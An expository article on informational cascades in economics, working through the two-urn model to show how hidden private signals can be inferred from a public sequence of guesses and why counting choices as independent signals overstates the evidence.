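# Inferring private signals from a public sequence of choices, and the error of counting choices as signals

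## What is visible and what is hidden when people choose in turn?

Economists use the term social learning for how people revise their beliefs after watching what others do. Tourists pick the restaurant with more diners in it, readers buy best-sellers, and a referee who hears that another journal has rejected a paper leans towards rejecting it too. The observer sees a choice but not the reasons for it. The choice carries some information, since the person who made it probably knew something, but how much depends on what that person knew and whom they had been watching. Since the early 1990s, game theorists have studied the problem with small models in which people choose one after another, each holding a private clue about an unknown fact. In these models, a careful observer can reason back from the choices to the clues, but it is easy to go wrong by treating every choice as a fresh clue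 when the later choosers were partly following the earlier ones.

Three papers of 1992 started this literature. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, asked why people do what everyone else is doing even when their own information points elsewhere. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently found much the same mechanism and used it to explain why mass behaviour can flip after a small shock. Welch (1992), in *Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades*, applied it to companies selling their shares to the public for the first time. If investors decide in sequence, the later ones can do best by ignoring their own information and imitating the earlier ones. Banerjee's formal model has a continuum of assets, only one of which pays anything, and some people receive no clue about which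 one it is. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch open with a simpler example that has two options and two possible clues. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), uses a slightly modified version of that example as its benchmark. The two-urn model below is that benchmark with a number filled in.

### The two-urn model

Two urns stand behind a screen. Urn A holds two balls marked a and one marked b, and urn B holds one marked a and two marked b. A fair coin toss determines which urn is in use, and nobody sees the result. The urn in use is the *state*, the fact that everyone is trying to guess.

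People then come forward one at a time, in a fixed order. Each draws a ball, looks at it privately, puts it back and announces a guess, A or B, which everyone later in the order hears. The ball is that person's *private signal*, and it matches the state with probability 2/3. Only a correct guess earns a prize. Laboratory experiments usually use urns and balls too, following the pattern Anderson and Holt set in 1997.

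Every ball goes back, so the signals are independent once the state is fixed. If urn A is in use, each person has a 2/3 chance of drawing an a, whatever the others drew. But to someone who does not know the urn, the draws are related, which is what makes it possible to learn from another person's ball. A first draw of a makes urn A more likely, which raises the chance of a second a from 1/2 to 5/9.

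People can see the *public history*, which is the guesses so far in order. They cannot see the state or the *signal history*, which is the full list of balls behind those guesses. Hiding the signal history matters a great deal, because if people could see the balls, the guesses would add no information, and a long enough line of people would identify the urn almost for certain, by the law of large numbers. Bikhchandani and colleagues deliberately chose the least informative arrangement, in which people observe only what their predecessors did.

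The prize depends on a person's own guess and not on anything that happens afterwards, so nobody gains by misleading or helping the people behind them. Each person names the state that looks more likely to them. An observer can therefore read a guess as an honest best judgement, but cannot assume that the guesser tried to make it informative.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of A are the probability of A divided by the probability of B. They start at 1 to 1.

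Bayes' rule gives the probability of A after some observation x as P(x | A) × P(A) / P(x), where P(x | A) is the probability of observing x if the state is A. The formula for B is the same with B in place of A. Dividing the first by the second removes P(x), and what remains is

P(A | x) / P(B | x) = P(A) / P(B) × P(x | A) / P(x | B).

The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more probable the observation is in state A than in state B. The new odds equal the old odds times this ratio. For a ball marked a, the ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/3, or 2, so one a signal doubles the odds of A and one b signal halves them. The probability equals the odds divided by the odds plus one, so odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 2/3, 4 to 1 is 4/5, and 8 to 1 is 8/9.

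Ratios for independent signals multiply, so an a and a b cancel, and only the surplus of one over the other matters. Three a's and no b's give odds of 8 to 1, and so do 53 a's and 50 b's.

Guesses also have likelihood ratios. The ratio for a guess of A is the probability that this person, in this position, says A if the state is A, divided by the probability that they say A if the state is B. If someone would say A whatever ball they drew, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and their guess doesn't change the odds.

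### The first three people

The model has two more assumptions. The first is a *tie rule* for what people do when both states look equally likely, and the standard rule here is that they follow their own signal. The second is that everyone knows the contents of the urns, the prize and the tie rule, knows that everyone else reasons by Bayes' rule, knows that everyone else knows this, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Banerjee assumes it outright. It is a demanding condition, but the model needs something like it, because the third person in line can interpret the second person's guess only by knowing how the second person interpreted the first person's.

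The first person's only evidence is one ball. If it is an a, the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of A, and the person guesses A. If it is a b, the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of B, and the person guesses B. Everyone who hears the guess can therefore tell which ball the person saw.

Suppose the first guess was A. The *public belief*, the probability of A given the guesses alone, is now 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1. If the second person draws an a, their odds rise to 4 to 1 and they guess A. If they draw a b, their odds fall to 1 to 1 and they guess B under the tie rule. The second guess therefore also reveals which ball was drawn.

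If the second guess is also A, everyone can work out that the first two balls were both a, and the public odds are 4 to 1 for A. The third person will then say A whichever ball they draw, because their odds for A are 8 to 1 if they draw an a and still 2 to 1 if they draw a b.

| Guesses so far | Public odds of A | Next person draws a | Next person draws b |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1, says A | 1 to 2, says B |
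| A | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1, says A | 1 to 1, tie, says B |
| B | 1 to 2 | 1 to 1, tie, says A | 1 to 4, says B |
| A, A | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1, says A | 2 to 1, says A |
| A, B or B, A | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1, says A | 1 to 2, says B |
| B, B | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2, says B | 1 to 8, says B |

A contrary signal makes the third person less confident but doesn't change their guess, although people often describe them as ignoring it. They think A has a probability of 2/3 after seeing a b, compared with 8/9 after seeing an a. Since A is still more likely, they guess A in both cases, and the next person hears only the guess.

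So the third guess has a likelihood ratio of 1. The fourth person faces the same public odds as the third, 4 to 1, and says A for the same reason, and so does everyone after that. If the first two guesses differ, their signals cancel and the third person starts from even odds, as the first did.

Taking people in successive pairs, the two balls match with probability 5/9. Once a pair matches, everyone afterwards repeats that pair's guess, whatever their own ball. The chance that no pair has matched after ten people is (4/9)⁵, under 2 percent. On average, only 3.6 people make a guess that depends on their own ball. The repeated guess is right four times in five, which is better than the two times in three that a person would manage alone, but far worse than the near-certainty that a long line of visible balls would give. The order of the balls also matters. Everyone after the first four people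 guesses A if the first four balls are a, a, b, b, and B if they are b, b, a, a, although the pooled evidence is the same in both cases and favours neither urn.

How much a guess reveals depends on the tie rule. In their original example, Bikhchandani and colleagues let people toss a coin when indifferent. A second guess of A may then come from somebody who drew a b and tossed the coin, so it multiplies the odds by only 5/4, instead of doubling them as it does under the standard rule. Two opening A's leave the odds at 5 to 2, and the guessing locks on the right side with probability 5/7, down from 4/5. Banerjee has people follow their own signal when indifferent, to keep copying to a minimum.

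In Banerjee's best-known illustration, slightly uneven starting odds replace a rule for breaking ties. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, and all of them start out believing there is a 51 percent chance that restaurant A is better. Ninety-nine have private signals favouring B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first and picks A. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, which leaves the 51 percent, so the second person also picks A and would have done so with either signal. The third person therefore learns nothing from the second person's choice and is in the same position. All hundred end up at A, although their signals taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

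### Cascades and herds

A *cascade* is a stretch in which people make the same choice whatever their private signals. In the two-urn model, it begins when one guess leads the other by two. Vives (2009) states in the textbook chapter *Learning from others and herding* that people use their own signals only while the public belief lies in a middle range. If signals are right two times in three, that range runs from 1/3 to 2/3. Outside it, a single contrary signal is too weak to change a person's choice. In the two-urn model, the public belief leaves the range at 4/5 or 1/5 and stays there.

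By the same arithmetic, outside evidence can easily break a cascade. Suppose that after a thousand guesses of A, someone draws a b and shows it to everyone. The public odds drop from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, so the next person to draw a b is at a tie and says B. One visible ball is enough because only two of the thousand guesses provided any evidence.

A *herd* is a run of people who all do the same thing from some point on. The term describes only what they did, whereas "cascade" means that they would have done the same with other signals. If the first two people both draw an a and say A, either of them would have said B with a different ball. From the third person on, everyone would say A whichever ball they drew. Early papers use the terms more loosely, and Banerjee used "herd behaviour" for essentially what the literature now calls a cascade.

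A herd can also last for ever without becoming a cascade. Vives describes a 1996 model of Gale's in which each investor privately sees a number, equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and the project pays the sum of everybody's numbers. The first person invests if their number is positive. If they invest, their number is 1/2 on average, so the second person invests too unless their own number is below −1/2. If both invest, the third does so unless theirs is below −3/4. Each new investment makes the run harder to break, but a sufficiently bad number would still break it, so each one shows that the investor's number was not among the worst. That adds a little to what everyone knows, whereas a further choice in a cascade adds nothing.

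Learning can also stall without agreement. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, let people's preferences differ and found that beliefs may settle at a point where the history is not decisive for anyone, while people of each type continue to divide between two actions. Uniform behaviour is therefore a poor test of whether choices still carry information. In the two-urn model, an observer can tell whether they do from the public history alone, because the rules everyone follows are known. The rules real people follow are not known, so Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, had to elicit their subjects' beliefs as well as their choices to tell cascades from herds.

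Suppose an observer hears four people in a row guess A. The first two must have drawn a, but the third and fourth could have drawn either ball, and the observer can't learn which from later guesses. The observer can still calculate the exact odds of A, which are 4 to 1, even though two of the four signals are unknown. An observer who mistook the four guesses for four a signals would put the odds at 16 to 1.

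## How are the private signals worked out from the choices?

The third and fourth balls behind the guesses AAAA are hidden, but the observer can still assign them probabilities. Urn A is probably in use and holds more a's than b's, so each hidden ball is more likely to be an a than a b. The observer can calculate the exact probabilities by applying Bayes' rule to the whole signal history, not just to which urn is in use.

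### Weighing the possible signal histories

The observer lists every possible signal history and works out how likely each one was both to arise and to lead to the choices that people actually made. Rescaling these weights so that they add up to 1 turns them into probabilities. With θ for the state, s₁ to sₙ for the signals and c₁ to cₙ for the choices, the rule is

P(s₁, …, sₙ | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ Σ_θ P(θ) × Π_i [ P(sᵢ | θ) × P(cᵢ | sᵢ, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁) ].

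The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", Σ sums over the two states, and Π multiplies over the people. The right-hand side follows the order of events. The coin toss picks an urn, and then each person in turn draws a ball and guesses.

The formula assumes that each ball depends only on the urn, and that each guess depends only on the guesser's own ball, the earlier guesses, and a coin toss if the tie rule calls for one. The urn affects a guess only through the balls, so θ doesn't appear in the last factor. If people whispered the colour of their ball to the next person in line, the second assumption would fail and the formula would give wrong answers.

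The last factor, P(cᵢ | sᵢ, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁), represents everything the observer believes about how people choose. In the two-urn model with the standard tie rule, it is always 1 or 0, because a person's ball and the earlier guesses determine their guess. Bikhchandani and colleagues expressed the same idea with sets in their 1992 paper. Others learn from a choice only that the person's signal belongs to the set of signals that would have led to that choice. The set may contain one signal or several, as it often does when signals vary in strength. If it contains every possible signal, others learn nothing from the choice.

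Sixteen signal histories are conceivable for the guesses AAAA, and twelve of them have a b in first or second place. Under the standard rule, a person in either place who drew a b would have guessed B, so those twelve get a weight of zero and four remain.

| Signal history | Weight from urn A | Weight from urn B | Probability given AAAA | Probability of A given these signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
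| a, a, a, a | 16/162 | 1/162 | 17/45 = 0.378 | 16/17 |
| a, a, a, b | 8/162 | 2/162 | 10/45 = 0.222 | 4/5 |
| a, a, b, a | 8/162 | 2/162 | 10/45 = 0.222 | 4/5 |
| a, a, b, b | 4/162 | 4/162 | 8/45 = 0.178 | 1/2 |

For example, the 8/162 in the second row is 1/2 for the coin toss, times 2/3 for each of the three a's, times 1/3 for the b. The weights add up to 45/162, so dividing each row's total by 45/162 gives the probabilities in the fourth column. The third ball is an a in the first two rows, which have a combined probability of 27/45, or 0.6. The probability that the fourth ball is an a is also 0.6. The weights from urn A add up to 36/162 and those from urn B to 9/162, so the odds of A are 4 to 1, as before.

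### Why the hidden signals are related

The third and fourth balls each have a 0.6 chance of being an a, and the table gives a probability of 0.378 that both are. Multiplying the two chances gives 0.36, which is slightly too low because the balls are not independent given the choices. This dependence is a general feature of the problem.

The draws are independent given the urn, so both hidden balls are a's with probability 4/9 if it is urn A and 1/9 if it is urn B. The observer doesn't know the urn, so they weight each case by the probability of that urn, which gives 0.8 × 4/9 + 0.2 × 1/9 = 0.378. If the fourth person shows everyone an a, urn A becomes more likely, and the chance that the third ball is an a rises from 0.6 to 17/27, about 0.63. If the fourth person shows a b, the chance falls to 5/9, about 0.56.

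So the signals are independent given both the state and the choices, and become related only when the state is unknown. When the state is known, hearing the second guess doesn't create a connection between the two balls that caused it, because the first ball can influence that guess only through the first guess, which the observer has already heard. This is an exception, since learning about a common effect usually creates a connection between its causes.

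Suppose instead that the observer doesn't hear the first guess, only that the second person said A, and that ties are settled by a coin toss. If the first ball was a b, the second must have been an a, since after two b's the second person would have said B. If the first ball was an a, the second could have been either. The two balls are therefore related even for somebody who knows the urn, which is why problems with part of the record missing are harder.

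### From the choices to the state

Someone who wants only the probability of the state doesn't need to list signal histories at all. The list doubles with every person and passes a million entries at the twentieth. But because each choice depends only on its maker's own signal and the earlier choices, the sum over all signal histories splits into separate small sums, one for each person:

P(cᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, θ) = Σ_s P(s | θ) × P(cᵢ | s, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁).

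This is the probability that person i makes the observed choice if the state is θ. The likelihood ratio of that choice is its probability in state A divided by its probability in state B. The odds of A after the whole public history are the starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratios of all the choices.

The observer has to work through the history in order. At each step, the public odds determine what the next person would choose with an a and with a b. Those two answers give the likelihood ratio of the person's actual choice, and multiplying the public odds by that ratio gives the odds for the next step. For AAAA under the standard rule, the ratios are 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the odds end at 4 to 1. *Naive counting*, the mistake of reading every choice as if it rested only on that person's own signal, uses a ratio of 2 for all four choices. The engineering paper *Interactive Sensing and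 Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) calls this procedure the "social learning filter" and also applies it to a state that changes over time.

Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, analyse the problem through an outside observer who sees every choice but no signals. The next person in line multiplies the observer's odds by the likelihood ratio of one private signal. An observer who had to guess could therefore do no better than repeat the most recent guess, because the last person to choose had all the observer's information and had also seen one ball. But the observer generally can't work out how confident that person was. The third person to say A may have been 8/9 or 2/3 sure, while the observer is 4/5 sure.

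The longer calculation, using the signal histories, must give the same answer, so it is a useful check. Once the signals are known, the choices give no further information about the state. The probability of A given the choices is therefore the average of the probabilities in the table's last column, each weighted by the probability of its signal history. This average is (17 × 16/17 + 20 × 4/5 + 8 × 1/2)/45 = 36/45 = 4/5.

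Shortcuts through the signals tend to go wrong. One is to find the most probable signal history and treat it as the true one. The most probable history behind AAAA is four a's, at 0.378, which would put the odds of A at 16 to 1. Naive counting gives the same answer, so an observer can make the best available guess about every ball and still reach odds for the urn that are four times too high. Another shortcut uses the expected numbers of balls, 3.2 a's and 0.8 b's. Their difference of 2.4 would imply odds of about 5.3 to 1, which is closer but still too high. Averaging the odds in the four rows, instead of the probabilities, gives 8 to 1.

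The first two shortcuts also share a deeper fault, which is that they count the first two balls twice. The observer gives the third ball a 0.6 probability of being an a only because the first two balls have already moved the public belief toward urn A, so that probability can't also be evidence for urn A.

### When a coin settles ties

All the figures so far depend on the tie rule. Bikhchandani and colleagues pointed out that if people toss a coin when tied, two opening A's can arise in two ways. Either both people drew an a, or the first drew an a and the second drew a b and chose A by coin toss.

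The general formula gives the probability of each possible pair of signals. Two a's have a weight of 4/18 from urn A and 1/18 from urn B, for a total of 5/18. An a followed by a b has a weight of 1/18 from each urn, after halving for the coin flip, for a total of 2/18. The signals were therefore a, a with probability 5/7 and a, b with probability 2/7. The weights from urn A add up to 5/18 and those from urn B to 2/18, so the probability of urn A is also 5/7.

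Averaging over the possible signal histories confirms that the urn is A with probability 5/7. Two a's would make the probability of A 4/5, and an a and a b would make it 1/2. These histories have probabilities 5/7 and 2/7, so the average is 5/7 × 4/5 + 2/7 × 1/2 = 5/7. The probability that the second ball was an a is also 5/7, but this is a coincidence that depends on signals being right two times in three. If signals are right 70 percent of the time, the second ball was an a with probability 0.73 and the urn is A with probability 0.75.

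A third person who hears two guesses of A and draws a b has odds of 5 to 4 in favour of A, and so still guesses A. The third and fourth guesses in AAAA therefore again add no information, and the probability of A stays at 5/7. Each hidden ball from the third onwards is an a with probability 5/7 × 2/3 + 2/7 × 1/3 = 4/7.

Under the coin rule, disagreement reveals more than agreement. If the first person says A and the second says B, the second must have drawn a b, because anyone with an a would have said A. The second guess then halves the odds of A, just as a visible b would. If the second person also says A, the odds of A are multiplied by only 5/4. An observer who gave agreement and disagreement equal and opposite weight would therefore be wrong even before a cascade began.

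Under the coin rule, 5/7 is also the chance that a cascade settles on the right urn. The formulas of Bikhchandani and colleagues give a probability of 5/9 that a correct cascade has started after two people, 2/9 that a wrong one has, and 2/9 that neither has. So five in seven of the cascades that have started are correct.

In *Logical gaps in the approximate solutions of the social learning game*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2013) argue that most analyses simply count choices, or update on each choice as though it were a signal. They present the same sum over signal histories used here as the first exact solution. Their general formula is right. For a third person who hears A, A and draws a b, it gives A a probability of 5/9, which matches the 5 to 4 odds calculated above. However, they wrongly give the two explanations of A, A probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, which would be correct only if the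 signals carried no information.

Their charge against earlier authors is also too broad. They list the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch among the works that count choices, but that paper gives both explanations of A, A. Under the standard tie rule, reading each choice as a signal is exact until a cascade starts. *Logical Models of Informational Cascades* (Baltag, Christoff and colleagues, 2013) uses that rule and calculates a probability of 2/3 for A when the third person's signal is b. That figure is correct for its model, while a model with coin tosses gives 5/9.

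In the two-urn game, the difference between 2/3 and 5/9 doesn't change anyone's guess, since both are above one half. Dai and colleagues found no large difference in accuracy between their method and simple counting in this game, so they changed it slightly. In the new version, people toss a coin unless one state has a probability of more than 0.6, and signals are right 70 percent of the time. A third person who hears A, A and draws a b should put the probability of A at 0.57 and toss the coin, but someone who counts choices gets 0.70 and says A. A mistaken run of A's can still be corrected after two guesses, and people who used the exact calculation were right more often. So misreading the signals may do no harm when people only have to say which state is more likely, but may matter when they need a certain degree of confidence before acting.

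### How much depends on the tie rule?

A third convention is to copy the previous person when tied. The second person then says A after an A whichever ball they drew, so a cascade begins with the second guess and only the first ball can be worked out from the guesses. The public odds of A stay at 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3, however many people repeat the guess. Each ball after the first therefore has a 5/9 chance of being an a (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3).

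The same four guesses therefore support quite different conclusions:

| How people settle ties | Second ball is a | Third ball is a | All four balls are a | Urn is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal | 1 | 0.600 | 0.378 | 0.800 |
| Toss a coin | 0.714 | 0.571 | 0.270 | 0.714 |
| Copy the previous person | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.210 | 0.667 |
| (Naive counting) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.941 |

The first three rows use different tie rules, and the probability of A falls as people become more willing to copy. The last row shows the probability an observer would assign to A by treating every guess as a signal, which is too high under all three tie rules.

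A tie rule can also favor one state, so that two mirror-image histories carry different amounts of evidence. Mossel and Tamuz have everyone who is tied choose the same fixed state. If that state is A, four guesses of A leave the probability of A at 2/3, because the second person would have said A with either ball. Four guesses of B put the probability of B at 4/5, because a second person who drew an a would have been tied and said A.

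Researchers disagree about how much the tie-breaking convention matters. Koessler and Ziegelmeyer (2000), in *Tie-breaking Rules and Informational Cascades*, argue that the cascade result depends heavily on it, and that without it other equilibria exist in which cascades need not occur. They also think experimenters should use other designs. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues regard the convention as a convenience, and say that slight changes to the game would remove the ties and leave similar results.

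Slight changes do remove the ties, but what an observer should infer depends on the direction of the change. Suppose the first person's signal is slightly more accurate than everyone else's. A second person who hears A and draws a b now strictly prefers A, so the second guess reveals nothing, and the probability of A after AAAA is about 2/3. If the first person's signal is slightly less accurate, the second person strictly prefers to follow the b. The second guess then reveals which ball that person drew, and the probability of A after AAAA is about 4/5. Cascades form in both cases, which supports the survey's claim about behaviour. But the probability an observer should infer from the choices still depends on a difference in accuracy too small for the observer to measure.

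### What a cascade hides for good

Inside a cascade, the factor P(cᵢ | sᵢ, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁) is 1 for an a and 1 for a b, so it drops out of the calculation. What remains for that person's signal is

P(sᵢ = a | c₁, …, cₙ) = P(A | c₁, …, cₙ) × P(a | A) + P(B | c₁, …, cₙ) × P(a | B).

Under the standard tie rule, an observer who has heard two A's gives the third ball a 0.6 chance of being an a before the third person says anything. The chance is still 0.6 after the third person says A, because the observer already knew that person would say A. This probability is only a forecast, the same one anyone would give for a fresh ball drawn from the urn by somebody who had made no guess.

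Later choices don't help, since they are equally uninformative, and even opening the urn would help only a little. If it turned out to be urn A, the third ball would be an a with probability 2/3, which is just the share of a's in that urn, because the third person's guess adds no information. Under the coin rule, the second person's guess of A did add some, and it raised the corresponding probability for the second ball from 2/3 to 4/5.

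In a long cascade the hidden signals have to be forecast together, because they all depend on which urn is in use. After a thousand A's under the standard rule, 998 balls are unknown and each has a 0.6 chance of being an a. The expected number of a's is about 599, but the true number is almost never close to that. With probability 0.8 the urn is A and about 665 of the hidden balls are a's, and with probability 0.2 the urn is B and about 333 are a's. An observer who treated the balls as independent would wrongly be nearly certain that the total was close to 599. Seeing the hidden balls would show which urn is in use, but the guesses don't reveal which of the two totals is correct.

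Even people who reason without error and know they might be in a cascade cannot always escape it by reflecting on this, because the information they would need never enters the public history. Baltag and colleagues proved this by modelling the urn game in a formal logic that covers what people know, what they know about one another's knowledge, and how each announcement changes both.

A guess of B in the middle of a run of A's needs separate treatment. Under the standard rule, nobody should say B after A, A, whichever ball they drew, so the observed history has probability zero in both states and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. Bikhchandani and colleagues handle this by assuming that later people carry on as though the deviator had made the expected choice. Someone watching real people would more naturally suspect that the person had made a mistake, or had trusted their own ball more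 than the model allows. The observer can represent either suspicion by replacing the ones and zeros in the choice factor with probabilities in between, and the odds after the surprising B then depend on which probabilities the observer uses.

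## What does a choice reveal when private signals vary in strength?

In the two-urn model, every ball is equally good evidence, so under the standard tie rule a guess reveals either the person's whole signal or nothing. Real signals vary in strength. One diner vaguely remembers a good review, while another ate at the restaurant last week. If people can still only say A or B, a guess shows only which side of a threshold the signal lay on, and the threshold moves with the public belief.

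### Reading a guess as a threshold

Suppose each person privately receives a number s between 0 and 1. Its density is 2s if the state is A and 2(1 − s) if the state is B, so high numbers are more common in state A and low ones in state B. The states start out equally likely and the ratio of the two densities is s/(1 − s), so someone who knows only their own s gives A a probability of s. A signal of 0.5 is uninformative, 0.9 is fairly strong evidence for A, and numbers very close to 0 or 1 are nearly proof of the state. Smith and Sørensen (2018) use these signals as their main example in *Observational Learning*, an encyclopedia entry on their own theory.

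If the public odds of A are r to 1, a person with signal s has odds of r × s/(1 − s). They say A if these odds are more than 1, which happens when s is above 1/(1 + r), the public probability of B. An exact tie has probability zero, so the tie rule, which mattered so much with urns, no longer matters.

The first person's threshold is 1/2. An observer who hears them say A knows that s was between 1/2 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely. Signals of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same guess. The public odds are now 3 to 1 for A, so the second person's threshold is 1/4. They would therefore say A even with a signal of 0.3, which on its own favours B.

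The rule for weighing signal histories still applies, with a continuous range of signals in place of two balls. The choice factor is 1 on one side of the threshold and 0 on the other, so the observer recovers a truncated distribution, which is the original distribution of s with one end cut off. To recover the exact value of s, the observer would need a more informative choice, such as an announcement of the person's exact probability.

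### Each guess adds two to the odds

The chance that s falls below a threshold t is t² in state A and 2t − t² in state B. A person with that threshold therefore says A with probability 1 − t² in state A and (1 − t)² in state B. The likelihood ratio of an A is

(1 − t²) / (1 − t)² = (1 + t) / (1 − t) = (r + 2) / r,

where the last step puts in t = 1/(1 + r). Multiplying the old odds r by this ratio gives r + 2. Every A adds exactly 2 to the odds of A, whatever they were before. Since the odds start at 1, a run of n A's brings them to 2n + 1.

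Someone who naively counts choices treats every A as if the person who chose it had used the first person's threshold of 1/2. Each A then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so n A's give odds of 3ⁿ.

| A's in a row | Latest A rules out signals below | Odds of A | Odds by naive counting | Probability of A | Probability of A if the next person says B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
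| 2 | 0.25 | 5 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 7 | 27 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 11 | 243 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 21 | 59,049 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 201 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 0.995 | 0.33 |

The tenth person's choice of A rules out only signals below 0.05. It lowers an observer's estimate of the chance that this person's signal favours B from 27.5 percent to 27.0 percent. This is almost a cascade, but each choice still reveals a little about the signal behind it.

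Ten visible signals would have been far better evidence than ten guesses. If the state is A, each visible signal adds 1 on average to the natural logarithm of the odds, so ten would typically take the odds to about 22,000 to 1. Ten guesses of A take them to 21 to 1, about as far as three typical signals would. Ten people could plausibly hold as much evidence between them as the naive figure of 59,049 to 1 implies, but it is a mistake to think that their guesses reveal all of it.

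The model is symmetric, so each B adds 2 to the odds of B. The order of the guesses matters a good deal. After two A's and a B, the odds of A are 4.3 to 1 if the B came first, 2.4 to 1 if it came second, and 0.45 to 1 if it came last. Naive counting gives 3 to 1 in all three cases, so it favours A even when the B came last and B is more likely.

### One dissenter against a long run

After ten A's, the eleventh person's threshold is 1/22. They say B with probability 1/484 if the state is A and 43/484 if it is B. A dissent is rare in either state but 43 times as likely in state B, so it cuts the odds of A from 21:1 to 21:43, and the probability of A from 0.95 to 0.33. Someone counting guesses would subtract one B from ten A's and still put the odds of A at 19,683:1.

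The last column of the table barely changes as the run gets longer. The probability of A is 1/4 if the first person says B and about 1/3 if someone says B after a million A's, so the million earlier guesses raise it by only about 0.08.

Smith and Sørensen call this the overturning principle, and it doesn't depend on the particular densities. It follows from Mossel and Tamuz's point that an outside observer can do no better than repeat the most recent guess. The dissenter heard the whole run of A's, however long it was, and still found B more likely.

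Smith and Sørensen ask whether one deviator could reverse a herd of a million, since their principle relies on common knowledge that everyone is rational. An observer who suspected that the deviator had made a mistake would change their beliefs much less.

### Bounded and unbounded signals

In this model a long run of A's can always end, because signals arbitrarily close to 0 sometimes occur. That isn't true of the urns, where a single ball can't move a person from even odds to a probability below 1/3 or above 2/3. Signals are *bounded* if a single signal can bring a person who starts from even odds only to some limit short of certainty, in both directions. They are *unbounded* if a single signal can, however rarely, bring a person arbitrarily close to certainty of either state. As Bikhchandani and colleagues note, signals can also be neither, for example if they can come close to proving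 A but not B.

The central result, which Smith and Sørensen proved in their 2000 paper, is that people are certain to learn the state eventually if signals are unbounded, and may settle on the wrong guess for good if signals are bounded. (The bounded case has a trivial exception, where the starting odds already have everyone making the right guess regardless of their signals.)

The proof uses the public odds of the wrong state. Suppose the state is A. Each guess multiplies the odds of B by the probability of that guess in state B divided by its probability in state A. The average of the new odds over the possible guesses, weighted by their probabilities in state A, equals the odds before the guess. In the worked model, the odds of B are 1/3 after one guess of A. The next guess lowers them to 1/5 with probability 15/16 or raises them to 7/3 with probability 1/16, so the average is again 1/3.

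The public odds on the wrong state against the true one are a non-negative martingale, meaning that they never fall below zero and their expected next value is always their present value. A standard theorem guarantees that such a quantity converges. The odds can't grow to infinity with positive probability, because their average would then exceed their starting value, so people never become certain of the wrong state. The odds also can't settle at a value where guesses are still informative, because the next guess would move them again. With unbounded signals, guesses are informative at every public belief short of certainty, so the odds must converge to zero, where everybody is certain of the truth.

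Guesses also settle down. Each dissent makes the public belief favor the other answer, so the belief could not converge if there were infinitely many dissents. The dissents must therefore end, and everyone after the last one guesses correctly.

When the strength of private signals is bounded, the public odds can settle short of certainty. Smith and Sørensen consider a case where the private probability s always lies between 1/3 and 2/3 and is spread evenly over that range when the two states are averaged. If a correct guess pays the same in both states, a run of A's moves the odds from 1 to 1.4, 1.65, 1.80 and 1.89, approaching 2 but never reaching it. Naive counting would have reached 29 to 1 by the tenth A. At odds of 2, even the strongest signal for B could not change a guess, but the odds stay below 2, so dissent is always possible.

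Such a herd can still be wrong. If the state is A, the odds of B start at 1 and end at either 1/2 or 2, and their average must stay at 1. They must therefore end at 1/2 with probability 2/3 and at 2 with probability 1/3, so one herd in three forms on the wrong guess and lasts forever.

As in Gale's investment model, the herd never becomes a cascade, and Smith and Sørensen show that the same is true for most familiar continuous distributions. They think the early papers gave cascades too much prominence by using signals with only a few possible values. But they also construct a continuous exception, in which bounded signals cluster near their two extremes, much as the balls in the urns do. With or without a cascade, an observer of a long run of A's remains unsure of the state, because the later guesses add either no evidence or shrinking amounts with a finite total.

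### How slowly guesses accumulate

Even with unbounded signals, people who eventually learn the truth may learn it very late. In *On the Efficiency of Social Learning* (2019), Rosenberg and Vieille call learning efficient if the expected number of wrong guesses is finite. Their *Supplement to "On the Efficiency of Social Learning"* solves the worked model exactly. If the state is B, the chance that the first n people all say A is close to 1/(πn), which is about 3 percent for ten people and 0.3 percent for a hundred.

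A wrong opening run is certain to end, but its expected length is infinite. The expected length is the sum over n of the chance that the run lasts at least n people. That chance falls roughly like 1/n, so the sum grows without limit. If people could see one another's signals instead of only their choices, the chance of a wrong guess would eventually fall by about 21 percent with each extra person, and the expected number of wrong guesses would be finite.

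Whether learning is efficient depends on how often very strong signals occur. Let F(x) be the probability, before anyone knows the state, that a private signal gives A a probability of x or less, and suppose that strong signals for A are as common as equally strong signals for B. Under Rosenberg and Vieille's condition, learning is then efficient exactly when the integral of 1/F(x) from 0 to 1 is finite. In the worked model F(x) = x, so the integral is infinite and learning is inefficient. This is a borderline case, because if F(x) shrinks like x^α near zero, learning is efficient for any α below 1 and inefficient for α of 1 or more. The condition also fails for normally distributed signals with equal variances, which are probably the most common choice in applied work.

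Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning*, measured the speed of learning by the natural logarithm of the public odds. This grows in proportion to the number of people when their signals are visible, but when only their guesses are visible, it grows more slowly for every unbounded distribution in which no single signal is conclusive. The difference can be slight if strong signals are common enough.

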